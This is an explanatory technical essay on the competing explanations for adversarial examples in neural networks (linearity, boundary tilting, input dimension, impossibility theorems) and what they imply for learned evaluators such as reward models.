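# Why neural networks have adversarial examples: the competing explanations and what each implies for learned evaluators

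## What has to be explained, and what it would mean for an evaluator to have no adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one found by searching for inputs that a trained neural network gets wrong but people would judge easily. The best-known kind is an ordinary input, such as a photograph the network labels correctly, changed so little that a person notices no difference. Most of the literature calls these "adversarial examples", but "small-change adversarial inputs" is more exact, since an input can mislead a network without resembling any ordinary one. Researchers have studied the phenomenon for more than a decade without settling its cause. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes a new explanation and finds no consensus about the earlier ones. The cause matters beyond image recognition because developers now use neural networks to score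 the output of other AI systems, and whether better training could rid such a scorer of adversarial inputs depends on what causes them.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the discovery in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would give each one a wrong label of their choosing. For an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they sought the change r that minimises the length ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel staying in its permitted range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise the sum of two terms, the size of the change and the network's loss for the label l. This method produced the wrong label for every image they tried, in every network. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average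 change over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The altered photographs in their published figure look like the originals, but AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich".

### The basic terms, on one small image

A grey-scale picture of a handwritten 3 from MNIST, the collection of digits on which Szegedy and colleagues made most of their measurements, has 28 by 28 pixels. Its 784 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, make it one point in a 784-dimensional input space. Every other picture of that format, including pure static, is another point. A classifier divides the space into ten regions, one per digit, and the decision boundary is the surface where its answer switches, say from 3 to 8. The input gradient consists of 784 rates, each measuring how fast the network's output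 for "8" rises as one pixel brightens. Together these rates give the direction in which that output changes fastest, and attacks such as the fast gradient sign method use the gradient to reach the boundary.

Perturbation size, usually written epsilon, is the limit on how far the altered picture may be from the original. Under the maximum norm, a limit of 0.1 means that no pixel may change by more than 0.1, although all of them may change at once. The Euclidean norm measures the length of the whole change, treated as a vector. In a picture with 784 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a length of 0.1 × √784, or 2.8.

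Almost no point in this space looks like a digit, and setting the pixels at random gives static. Real 3s differ from one another in a modest number of ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and the size of the loops. Real digits occupy a thin, curved sheet called the data manifold. Its codimension is the number of dimensions in the whole space minus the number in the sheet, so if twenty numbers were enough to describe any 3, the codimension would be 784 − 20 = 764.

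### The puzzle and the first answer to it

The discovery of adversarial examples was strange because the classes are not crowded together. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images with different labels in four standard datasets. Apart from a handful of noisy or duplicate images, the smallest distances were three to seven times the perturbation size that attacks normally use. So there is a boundary that leaves a comfortable margin around every one of these images. The boundaries of trained networks instead lie very close to nearly every image, yet the networks still label new images correctly.

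Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs form "pockets" of extremely low probability. A test set would practically never contain one, yet the pockets are dense, much like the rational numbers among the reals, so one lies near almost any picture. The comparison cannot be literally right, because the network's output varies continuously with its input, so any picture it correctly classifies by a clear margin has a small ball around it with no errors inside. The looser idea of many scattered pockets was reasonable in 2013, because random noise rarely lands in one. In their illustration with digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the pictures hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, while changes found by search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, caused all of them to be misclassified.

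A nearly flat boundary close to the picture can explain that contrast without scattered holes. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) works out this case. A random change in d dimensions runs almost parallel to the boundary, with only about 1/√d of its length directed towards it, so random noise has to be about √d times as large as a well-chosen change to cross it. That factor is 28 for the handwritten 3 and about 400 for the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. If the search for a change is confined to a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor is √(d/m), so searching 1% of the dimensions requires a change ten times as large as searching all of them. On four trained networks, the measured averages agreed with this formula to within 10%.

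Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) later provided more direct evidence in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They started from 100 images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image they looked for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for fifty directions. They also sampled random directions in between. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and for ordinarily trained networks the changes to the image were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. Fifty directions are few in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the search gives only upper bounds on the distances. But these bounds are enough to count against isolated pockets, because the boundary comes close across a broad, connected region.

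### What else an explanation must cover

Random noise is weak whenever the boundary is close and fairly flat, so predicting this weakness is little evidence for an explanation. It is harder to explain why the boundary is close at all.

Transfer between networks is a more demanding test. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They then tested the second network on images altered with the changes that had fooled the first. At their minimal size these changes hardly worked, causing an error rate of 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. Enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, they caused an error rate of 43%, against 2.7% for equally strong noise. So the two networks had weaknesses in similar directions despite sharing no training images, which the accidents of one training run cannot explain. Stevinson,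 Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that existing accounts still lack a mechanism, at the level of a network's internal representations, for why attacks transfer.

High accuracy does not protect a classifier either. Two of the networks in the 2013 experiments misclassified about 1.6% of test digits, and a change of about 0.06 per pixel was enough to fool them. A plain linear classifier with a test error of 7.4% needed a change of the same size. Because linear classifiers are also vulnerable, depth cannot be a necessary part of the explanation, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stressed. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 deep ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to be more vulnerable. In newer measurements, Paiton and colleagues found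 that the training method affects the distance to the decision boundary much more than test accuracy does.

### From classifiers to evaluators

A classifier picks one of a fixed set of labels, whereas a learned evaluator returns a number that is supposed to track how good something is. Examples include reward models that score a language model's answers during training, language models that judge other systems' work, and value networks that game-playing programs use to estimate who is winning. An evaluator's errors vary in size and there is no single boundary to cross, so somebody has to decide how large a gap between score and true worth counts as a failure.

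The bigger difference is that an evaluator's score usually goes to an optimiser, such as a training procedure that shifts a language model towards high-scoring answers or a program that keeps the best of a thousand drafts. An optimiser moves towards whatever scores well, and unless its designers add a constraint, it can move far from ordinary inputs. The restriction to small changes was a convention of the literature after 2013. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces attacks on learned classifiers back to work on spam filters in 2004, in which an attacker could alter every character of an e-mail. For evaluators, the broader notion is the overscored input, meaning any input, however odd, whose score is far above its true worth.

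Saying that an evaluator has no adversarial inputs could mean that no slight change to an ordinary input can make its verdict wrong. A much stronger claim is that there are no overscored inputs anywhere in the input space. In practice, engineers can only check whether a given search, with its particular starting points and budget, finds any adversarial inputs.

A one-dimensional example shows how these claims differ. Suppose answers differ only in a property x, which lies between 0 and 1 for ordinary answers. True worth equals x up to x = 1 and 2 − x after that, so it peaks at 1. The evaluator's score equals true worth except between 6.9 and 7.1, where it has a narrow bump that reaches 5 at x = 7, although true worth there is −5. If x shifts by 0.1 from an ordinary answer, the score changes exactly as true worth does. This evaluator therefore has no small-change adversarial inputs and makes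 no errors on ordinary answers, but it overscores by ten points at x = 7. Whether a search finds the bump depends on its method. A hill-climber that starts at 0.3 and takes small steps stops at x = 1, while a scan from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01 lands on the bump about twenty times.

The scan takes little computation in one dimension, but with 784 pixels and only ten grey levels for each, there would be 10^784 pictures to score. Sampling cannot show that a space of that size contains no overscored inputs, so the strong claim needs a proof, or at least a good argument about how the network computes its score.

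A trained classifier can show the same separation. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, a task where the right answer is known exactly. After 50 million training points, their network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a search along the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The network also assigned points more than 2 units from the centre to the inner sphere with high confidence. The search found no misclassified points in versions of the task with fewer than 100 dimensions, but Gilmer and colleagues warn that this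 does not prove there were none.

### Better-trained in what sense?

"Better-trained" is as loose a phrase as "no adversarial inputs", but it often means a lower test error. For the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues proved that if any classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of one in a hundred and about 0.21 for one in a million, so reducing the error rate ten-thousandfold only roughly doubles the limit. Test error is even less informative about overscored inputs far from the data, as the bump at x = 7 illustrates.

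It can also mean more data of the same kind. On the sphere task, this worked perfectly for one network and failed for another. The first was a simple network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. Trained on fresh points throughout, it learned a boundary lying wholly between the two spheres, so it correctly classified every point on either sphere, inside the inner one or outside the outer one. This learned classifier therefore had no adversarial inputs, even in the strong sense. When the same network was trained on a fixed set of a million points, more than half of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, though its errors were too rare to show up in 20 million random test points. The second network, which had two hidden layers, still made errors with an unlimited supply of data. More data removed adversarial inputs where the architecture already suited the problem, and nobody can count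 on having such an architecture for photographs or essays.

A third thing people may have in mind is stronger regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. In the 2013 experiments, raising that penalty from its lightest to its heaviest setting increased the change needed to defeat a linear classifier from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised test error from 7.4% to 20%. The fourth is adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to maximise its error. This is the only one of the four that targets adversarial inputs directly. Paiton and colleagues found that it moves the decision boundary further from the images and flattens it.

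### Mechanisms and impossibility theorems

A mechanistic explanation attributes adversarial inputs to something specific in the network, its training or its data, and predicts that removing that cause will remove them. Impossibility theorems, such as the bound for the spheres, are derived from the geometry of high-dimensional data and are meant to apply to every classifier, however it works.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves a more general result. It assumes that a smooth function generates images from many independent random numbers, and shows that most images must then be close to one that the classifier labels differently. The paper notes that the theorem would also apply to human vision, so if people are robust to small changes, natural images do not fit the assumption. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust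 classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in regions of small volume, a condition that a thin data manifold could satisfy.

Measurements on real images suggest that geometry allows classifiers to be considerably more robust. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that the theorems are no reason to give up on more robust classifiers. For CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated that the best possible classifier could fail on as few as 6.3% of images, though this does not show that any training procedure could find that classifier. Some theorems also cover fewer cases than their papers' titles suggest. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a single small step along the gradient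 is very likely to flip the answer of a convolutional network, the usual type for images, but the proof covers only untrained networks with random weights.

For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network they trained had fewer errors, 0.7%, but at an average distance of only 1.3. High-dimensional geometry alone does not account for this fivefold difference, so some further mechanism must explain it.

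## Linearity: many small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products to get a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, whose sign decides the class. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight and decreases every input that has a negative one, which makes the change η = ε·sign(w). Input i then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score. If the average size of a weight is m, the total shift is ε·m·n. With ε and m fixed, the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy based the best-known explanation of adversarial examples on this sum in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

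A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has n = 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size m = 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single brightness step too small to see, then changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a logistic classifier, which converts the score into a probability, that is enough to go from 95% confidence in one class to 95% confidence in the other. If the signs of the changes are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by ε·m·√n, or about 0.015.

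### From one layer to deep networks

Near any particular input, a deep network is approximately a linear function whose weights are the input gradient at that input. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that this approximation stays good over the full distance an attack moves the input, because engineers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. For example, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

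Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies the linear recipe to the gradient of the training loss: η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where J is the loss of a network with parameters θ on input x with correct label y. The attack needs one gradient computation per image, whereas the 2013 method ran an optimiser for many steps.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier, which computes one linear score per digit, misclassified 99.9% of the altered images with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1. A change of 0.25 per pixel is plainly visible on a digit, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it, arguing that an MNIST pixel practically records only ink or no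 ink and that people still read the altered digits easily. They illustrated the attack on ImageNet with a photograph for which an ε of only 0.007 was enough.

The success of such a crude attack is decent evidence that the gradient at the original image still points in a harmful direction at the end of the step. It is weaker evidence that the network is linear along the step, because the attack can also succeed if the loss rises unevenly.

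Several control experiments fit the linear account. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of images altered to fool it, although averaging should have cancelled out the quirks of individual networks. Training a network on randomly perturbed digits, with ε added to or subtracted from each pixel, left an error rate of 86.2% under attack. This follows from the formula, because random noise on average does not shift the weighted sum for any set of weights. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which is less linear and responds strongly only near a stored pattern, still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its errors were far less confident, averaging 1.2%. RBF networks of this kind generalise poorly, however.

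Linearity could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. An attack on one network works on a second if it points even roughly along the second one's gradient and ε is large enough, and networks trained on the same task may well learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by altering digits to fool the maxout network, then giving them to the softmax classifier and the RBF network. When both networks in a pair made a mistake, maxout and softmax chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for maxout and the RBF network. The gap supports a shared linear component. But 54.3% is far above the roughly 11% expected from random choice among nine wrong digits, and some of the agreement may reflect which digits look alike.

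### Do more inputs make a classifier more vulnerable?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the formula leaves out the growth of the score w·x, which is also a sum of n terms. If the pixels and weights keep the same distribution as n grows, the score grows in proportion to n, and the ratio between the attack's effect and the score stays constant.

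They checked this with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin, trained to tell 3s from 7s. They enlarged the MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels by interpolation and added a little noise at both sizes. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Making the classifier mislabel 99% of the digits took changes of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel at either size, so the classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many inputs.

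The objection holds when added inputs carry as much signal as the existing ones. For a linear classifier, the smallest ε that can flip the answer is |w·x| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), the score divided by the total size of the weights. Suppose there are 784 inputs, each with weight 0.01 and a typical value of 0.2 in the direction of the correct class. The score is 1.57, the weights total 7.84, and the attacker needs ε = 0.2. If the number of inputs rises to 40,000 and the new ones have the same signal and weight as the old, the score and the total both grow 51-fold, so the attacker still needs 0.2. Enlarging an image of a digit has roughly this effect.

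Suppose instead that the 39,216 new inputs contain nothing about the class, but training leaves a weight of 0.001, positive or negative, on each. The typical score is still 1.57, but the absolute values of the weights now total 47, so ε = 0.033 is enough. This weakness has almost no effect on test accuracy, because if the new inputs vary randomly by about 0.05, their effects mostly cancel and they disturb the score by only about 0.01. An attacker can instead choose the direction of each change so that they all move the score the same way.

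The same ratio explains another of Tanay and Griffin's examples. They defined two classes of 100×100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class put weights near zero on the noise and equal weights on the right half. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, which people also see as halfway between the classes. That takes a change of 0.5 per pixel at any image size. A linear classifier can therefore be free of adversarial inputs of this kind if it ignores everything irrelevant.

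Tanay and Griffin also pointed out that attacks on linear digit classifiers look different from attacks on deep networks. The change that makes a linear classifier label a 3 as a 7 is visible and resembles the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, while the change that fools a deep ImageNet network is faint and looks like static. The linear formula alone does not predict this contrast. Their own explanation relies on the angle between the classifier's boundary and the boundary midway between the class averages.

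### What changes with dimension in practice

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, worked out the effect exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. If the model has weights β and the attacker can change each input feature by up to δ, the worst squared error on an example with input x and target y is (|y − β·x| + δ‖β‖₁)², where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If δ instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, the Euclidean length of β replaces ‖β‖₁.

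One of their examples has k weak features, each equal to y/√k plus noise of similar size. The best predictor gives every feature the weight 1/√k. As features are added, its mean squared error, 1/k, shrinks toward zero, but ‖β‖₁, the sum of its absolute weights, is √k and grows without limit. With 10,000 features, the mean squared error is 0.0001, yet adding 0.05 to every feature moves the prediction by 5, although y itself typically lies within 1 or 2 of zero. The example is a little unfair, because each feature is only about 0.014 in size, much smaller than the change of 0.05. If the change to all the features together is instead limited to a Euclidean length of δ, the prediction moves by at most δ, however many features there are.

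Part of the dispute over dimension is therefore about how to measure a change to the input. In Ribeiro and Schön's simulations, adding features to a model that already had more features than training examples made it more robust to attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change, but less robust to attacks that limit the change to each coordinate. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) traces such failures to a mismatch between the fitting procedure, which keeps the Euclidean length of the weights small, and the attack, whose effect depends on the sum of their absolute values.

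*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected the original formula for neural networks. That formula treats the average weight m as fixed, but engineers normally start training from random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, to keep signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. The attack's effect ε·m·n then grows as √n. For the photograph above, weights of size 1/√n would be 0.0026, and the shift would be about 1.5 instead of 5.9.

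Tanay and Griffin's objection fails for such a network because, with random weights, the contributions of the image's own pixels largely cancel. As the image gets larger, the score therefore stays about the same size while the attack's effect grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n growth for a broad class of ReLU networks at the start of training, both fully connected and convolutional. To test trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Accuracy did not depend on image size, but the total size of the gradient grew as √n, and vulnerability grew with it. Training on attacks removed the dependence on image size when the regularisation was strong, but accuracy began to fall at about the same point.

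This is almost the same manipulation as Tanay and Griffin's, but with the opposite result. The most likely reason is that their linear classifier learned smooth weights, practically an enlarged copy of its weights for small digits, and the convolutional networks did not. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on test images. They suggested that networks tend to revert to their initial gradients away from the training points. With more inputs, more leftover weights can add up, but whether they do depends on the model and how it is trained.

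Copying pixels adds no detail, so neither experiment tests sharper images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks on three collections of images, each network at a single size, and found that attacks became easier as resolution rose. The table below gives the change needed to fool two networks, both trained on attacks, on 90% of the vegetable seed images they had classified correctly. The per-pixel figures are the square roots of the mean squared changes the paper reports.

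| Network | Change per pixel at 64×64 | Change per pixel at 400×400 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 0.026 | 0.0047 | 5.5-fold |
| ResNet-50 | 0.016 | 0.0066 | 2.4-fold |

If the attack's effect grew as √n, the reduction would be 6.25-fold, so the measured trend is in the right direction but varies a good deal between designs. The impossibility theorems do not explain the trend. Those that rely on probability spreading through high-dimensional space require each class to occupy a sizeable share of that space, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that a class's volume shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. With their measured values, one such theorem shows only that an attack's probability of success is at least some negative number, which is true of any probability. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from how geometry interacts with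 real data or from the networks' architecture.

### How linear are trained networks?

A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of very many regions, and its gradient changes only where some unit switches on or off. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) devised an algorithm that finds every region a straight line passes through. They applied it to the line from an image to the version perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. On the strictest reading of the linear explanation, both images should lie in the same region.

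Sotoudeh and Thakur found many regions between the image and the attack. For an ordinarily trained network, the median line towards an attack crossed 1.36 times as many regions as a random line of the same length. The excess was modest, and there was none for about a quarter of the images. They acknowledged that Goodfellow's argument does not strictly need a single region, only a gradient that stays roughly the same along the line. So they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line, and found an average discrepancy of more than 250%.

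That is a serious problem for the claim that deep networks behave almost linearly on the way to an adversarial input, but it does not quite refute it, because the gradient can change greatly in directions the attack does not use while the slope along the attack stays harmful. For changes of 0.5% of the pixel range on CIFAR-10, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the gradient almost perfectly predicted how many images an attack would fool, whichever training method they used. A linear approximation can evidently predict an attack's success well even where the network has many small kinks.

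Sotoudeh and Thakur's other finding is harder to reconcile with the slogan that networks are "too linear". The same change of input crossed up to five times fewer regions in networks trained to resist attacks, so the robust networks were more linear. They left open whether fewer regions make a network robust, robustness reduces the number of regions, or something else causes both.

The formula ε·m·n already allows for this. A classifier is easy to fool when its total gradient is large relative to its score, so a linear classifier with a gentle slope is safe. Goodfellow and colleagues were right that linearity is enough to produce adversarial inputs once the weights are large in total, but they blamed linearity too much, and steepness is the more likely cause.

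### Theorems about random weights

Mathematicians have since proved versions of the linear argument, but for networks with random weights and no training. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that in most random ReLU networks whose layers get narrower, most inputs x have an adversarial change of length about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions, and that following the gradient finds it. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proved that one gradient step is enough for two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the result to deeper fully connected ones. It also explains that such proofs show why so simple a method finds adversarial inputs, which the impossibility theorems can't do even when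 they show that such inputs exist nearly everywhere.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove a comparable result for convolutional networks. They assume that the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, with the standard scaling for initialization. The number of layers must stay fixed, and the number of channels must not grow too much from one layer to the next. The activation function must be smooth, so the theorem covers smoothed versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself. Under these conditions, for any input whose values lie between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length flips the network's answer with probability at least 0.95.

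The proof follows Goodfellow's argument and supplies its missing steps. With high probability, the output is at most a in absolute value, the gradient at the input has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope therefore stays at least 2C/3 over that distance. Following the gradient for the full distance moves the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The bound on the distance does not grow with the size of the image, so as images get larger, the change shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the image, provided most pixels are not close to zero.

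These theorems show that a network is sensitive before any training. They don't address error, because a random network has no correct answers. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, so the assumption that they are independent no longer holds. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that the near-constant gradient in the proof may not persist after training either. The theorems imply that training has to remove the sensitivity for a network to be robust, but they don't establish whether it does.

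### Scores that keep rising

The linear argument has a more direct consequence for evaluators, which does not depend on the changes being small. If a score is linear, moving an input a distance t in the direction of the weights w raises the score by t‖w‖. The input's true worth does not keep rising along that line, so the score eventually far exceeds it. Limits on the input only cap the excess. In a classifier with 150,528 weights of size 0.01, an image with every pixel set to whichever extreme raises the score will score about 750 points above a uniform mid-grey image. A change of 5.9 points was enough to reverse a confident answer in the same classifier.

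Deep ReLU networks share this weakness to some extent. A network with finitely many units has finitely many linear regions, so any straight line through its input space eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, the network's raw output stays constant or changes at a fixed rate. An evaluator whose score rises without limit in even one direction gives some inputs scores that are too high, however well it ranks the answers in its test set.

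Goodfellow and colleagues observed the effect when they fed 10,000 images of static to digit classifiers. Their maxout network assigned some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% in these mistakes. The softmax classifier did so for 59.8% of the images, and the RBF network, whose response weakens as inputs get farther from its stored patterns, did so for none. The researchers then trained a maxout network to reject all the static without harming its performance on real digits, but a single gradient step from static produced new images that fooled it.

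This doesn't prove that every deep evaluator must have overscored inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, unlike linear classifiers, can at least represent functions that resist attack. They relied on the universal approximation theorem, under which a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Some of these functions stay constant near every training image yet give different classes different outputs, which no linear function can do.

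The theorem leaves open whether training would find such a function, and ordinary training does not require one. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried models with enough built-in curvature to resist attacks, all of them fitted even their training data badly. They concluded that the properties that make networks easy to train also make them easy to fool, and hoped that better optimisation methods would eventually remove this conflict.

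## Boundary tilting: a boundary that leans close to the data

Steep gradients put a decision boundary close to the data, but they don't explain why training would produce such a boundary when the classes lie far apart. Tanay and Griffin, who had rejected the linear explanation, offered a geometric answer. To separate two classes, a boundary has to cross the data manifold between them. It also extends beyond the manifold into parts of the input space that contain no data, where it can run at any angle. If it crosses the manifold at a right angle, an input can reach it only by moving along the manifold towards the other class. If it leans until it is almost parallel to the manifold, it passes close to most of the data, and a short step off the manifold crosses it.

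Suppose inputs have two properties, x and z. Property x lies between −1.5 and −0.5 in class A and between 0.5 and 1.5 in class B. Property z is unrelated to the class and varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier that uses only x has its boundary at x = 0, a distance of 1 from the average member of each class. Tilting the boundary by 89 degrees makes the score roughly 0.0175x + z. In class B, x still contributes at least 0.0087 to the score, almost nine standard deviations of z, so the classifier makes practically no mistakes. But lowering z by 0.018, a larger difference than ever turns up in a test set, is enough to move an average member of class B across the boundary.

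### Measuring the lean

Tanay and Griffin measured a boundary's tilt relative to that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the closer average. This classifier's boundary lies halfway between the two averages, perpendicular to the line joining them. The deviation angle δ of any other linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector and that line.

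If the two class averages are 2D apart, a boundary through their midpoint that is tilted by an angle δ from the nearest-centroid boundary lies D·cos δ from each average. The nearest-centroid boundary lies D from each, so a boundary tilted by 81 degrees is about 6 times closer to the averages, and one tilted by 89 degrees is about 57 times closer.

Their measure of adversarial strength starts by reflecting the average i of one class in the boundary, as in a mirror, which gives a point m(i). If j is the average of the other class, the strength is

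s = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ ).

The strength s is zero when the reflection lands exactly on the other average, and it approaches a right angle as the boundary gets closer to i. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the two averages, s equals the deviation angle. If it passes nearer to one average, that class is easier to attack than the other.

A strongly tilted boundary can be accurate only if the data hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. Let v be the variance of the data along the classifier's original direction and v_z the variance along the direction of the tilt. If the data follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, tilting from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂ changes the class of this share of the inputs:

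(1/π) · [ arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₁) ].

In Tanay and Griffin's example, v is 1, v_z is 10⁻⁶, and the boundary tilts from 9 to 81 degrees. Only 0.2% of the inputs change class, compared with 40% if the variances were equal. Tilting to 89 degrees reclassifies only 1.8%. These figures are too high for well-separated classes, because the formula assumes that the data are densest at the boundary. If v_z is zero, no input changes class at any angle short of 90 degrees, so no training example can counteract the tilt.

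### Mirror classes and three types of adversarial input

Reflection also gives a strict condition for a linear classifier to have no adversarial inputs. Reflecting every member of class I across the boundary must produce exactly class J. The two classes of half-noise images from the previous section meet this condition, because reflection turns the black half white and leaves the noise unchanged. Only the nearest-centroid boundary can meet the condition, because reflecting one class onto the other also moves its average onto the other's average.

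Few real classes are mirror images of each other. The condition is also stricter than the usual meaning of "adversarial", because it counts any reflected image that falls outside the other class, even one that people could not classify either. Tanay and Griffin therefore used the nearest-centroid classifier as a baseline and compared other linear classifiers by deviation angle and error rate. This gave them three types of adversarial input:

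- Type 0 affects even the nearest-centroid classifier, because the classes are not mirror images.
- Type 1 is the price of accuracy. It appears as the boundary tilts away from the nearest-centroid one towards the most accurate linear boundary, and each increase in the angle lowers the error rate.
- Type 2 comes from tilting further than the most accurate boundary requires. Some other classifier is then at least as accurate and harder to fool, so the extra tilt is pure overfitting.

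### Regularisation and its limits

Tanay and Griffin deliberately produced type 2 by replacing 5% of the half-noise images with pure static. Since a classifier can only guess the labels of the static, its error rate on new images cannot fall below 2.5%. With suitable regularisation, a support vector machine misclassified some training images and had a deviation angle of about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, it fitted every training image, including the static, and the angle rose to about 87 degrees. A faint, static-like change could then fool it. Although the classifier was linear, the change looked like those that fool deep ImageNet networks.

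The unregularised machine made the distance from the boundary to the *nearest* training image as large as possible, as it was designed to. With static in the training set, it could do this only by using directions in which the images hardly vary, and the *average* distance fell sharply.

An experiment on handwritten 3s and 7s varied the regularisation over six orders of magnitude. With the strongest setting, the deviation angle was about 4 degrees and the weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. With the weakest, the angle was about 83 degrees and the weights looked like noise. Test error was lowest in between, where the classifier used each direction roughly in proportion to how much the digits vary along it. With weaker regularisation than that, training error fell towards zero while test error rose, and the boundary tilted along directions of low variance. It never tilted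 along directions with no variance, which are useless for fitting the training set.

The same regularisation failed after standard preprocessing. Tanay and Griffin separately tested rescaling every pixel to the same variance and whitening, which rescales the principal components of the images in the same way. Each time they chose the regularisation that performed best. The error rates were 1.2% and 1.5%, slightly better than without preprocessing, but the deviation angles were about 86 and 90 degrees. After whitening, a change on the order of 10⁻¹⁸ could flip the answer, because the rescaling had magnified rounding errors in components that should have had no variance.

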